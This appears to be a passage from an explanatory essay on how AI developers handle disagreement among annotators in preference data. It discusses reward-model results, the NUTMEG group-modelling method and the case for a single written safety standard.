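| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule roughly halved failures compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, but lowered accuracy by two points. Predicting a range without using it made the failures more common. The researchers tested the reward models directly, so the table doesn't show how chatbots trained with them would behave. The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, and disagreement between people may be harder to learn.

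In the video game example, the cautious rule would favour reply B, because 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But this works only if the cautious annotators are still in the data. Once the buyer removes them, the labels contain no objections to A, and nothing in them would lead the reward model to predict a wide range of scores for it. The rule also has a political drawback, because any sizeable group that dislikes a response can lower its score, even if the company considers the group's objections unreasonable.

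A developer can model each group separately instead of looking for a compromise. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE so that every group has its own correct answer to each item. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% of them in the majority. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assumed one correct answer still recovered the majority's view but increasingly missed the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of how carefully each annotator worked had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

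This approach is expensive when a group is small. For a group that made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG found the right answer 92% of the time with five labels per item. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to match that accuracy. With five randomly assigned annotators, there is a 59% chance that nobody from the smaller group labels a given item. Assigning annotators deliberately would be cheaper than buying more labels for every item.

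The simulation also makes the method's task easier, because everyone in a group shares the same view and the researchers know who belongs to which group. On real data, Ivey and colleagues predicted politeness ratings better with NUTMEG's labels than with the alternatives, but found no significant difference for offensiveness. To use the method, a buyer would usually need personal data about its annotators, and the variation within groups in DICES suggests that race and gender would often be the wrong way to divide them.

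A developer with separate models still has to decide which one serves which user. Users could choose for themselves if the models differ only in length or format. But if the cautious annotators in the disagreement about the video game are worried about what other people might do with a full answer, giving those annotators a more cautious chatbot wouldn't address their concern.

Clearer guidelines are the cheapest alternative, and they suit cases where annotators interpret a task differently. About a fifth of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined involved an unclear request, so a rule for such requests could settle many of them. A rule about length could settle many more, but only by telling annotators to set their own tastes aside. Agreement would then rise because annotators followed the rule, and the company would learn nothing about which length its users prefer.

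### The case for one standard

For some questions, a company should enforce a single answer. If 40% of annotators prefer a response that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the company has no reason to preserve their view in the reward model. Coyne thinks gold labels and agreement rates are suitable checks when annotators are applying the designers' standard or reporting facts. He considers agreement rates unsuitable when the labels are meant to reflect a population's preferences, or when the annotators have the authority to decide, because there is then no reason to expect agreement.

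The case for a single policy is less clear for safety rules than for facts, because careful people disagree about safety rules, but there are good reasons to have one. Users can learn what to expect, and outsiders can criticise a written rule more easily than a preference implicit in thousands of labels. A company may also want to protect people who never use the chatbot. Sachdeva and colleagues defend the value of different sensitivities to hate speech but reject some, such as those that reinforce white supremacy.

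A company with such a policy also has to evaluate the result carefully. In WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores chatbots' replies, Zhang and colleagues identified 21 examples where people might disagree about whether to help or refuse. The language model always scored the reply that helped higher. A developer that trained its chatbot to follow a cautious rule could therefore conclude from its WildBench scores that the chatbot had got worse.

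The company can enforce a rule without removing people who disagree with it. Suppose it decides that the chatbot should help with the video game but leave out anything resembling a real plan, as reply B does. It can write this rule down, explain it to all 100 annotators, and test whether they can apply it. Even the 60 who personally prefer A can pass, and anyone who fails has misapplied a rule they had a chance to read. But the company can't present the resulting labels as evidence of what the public wants.
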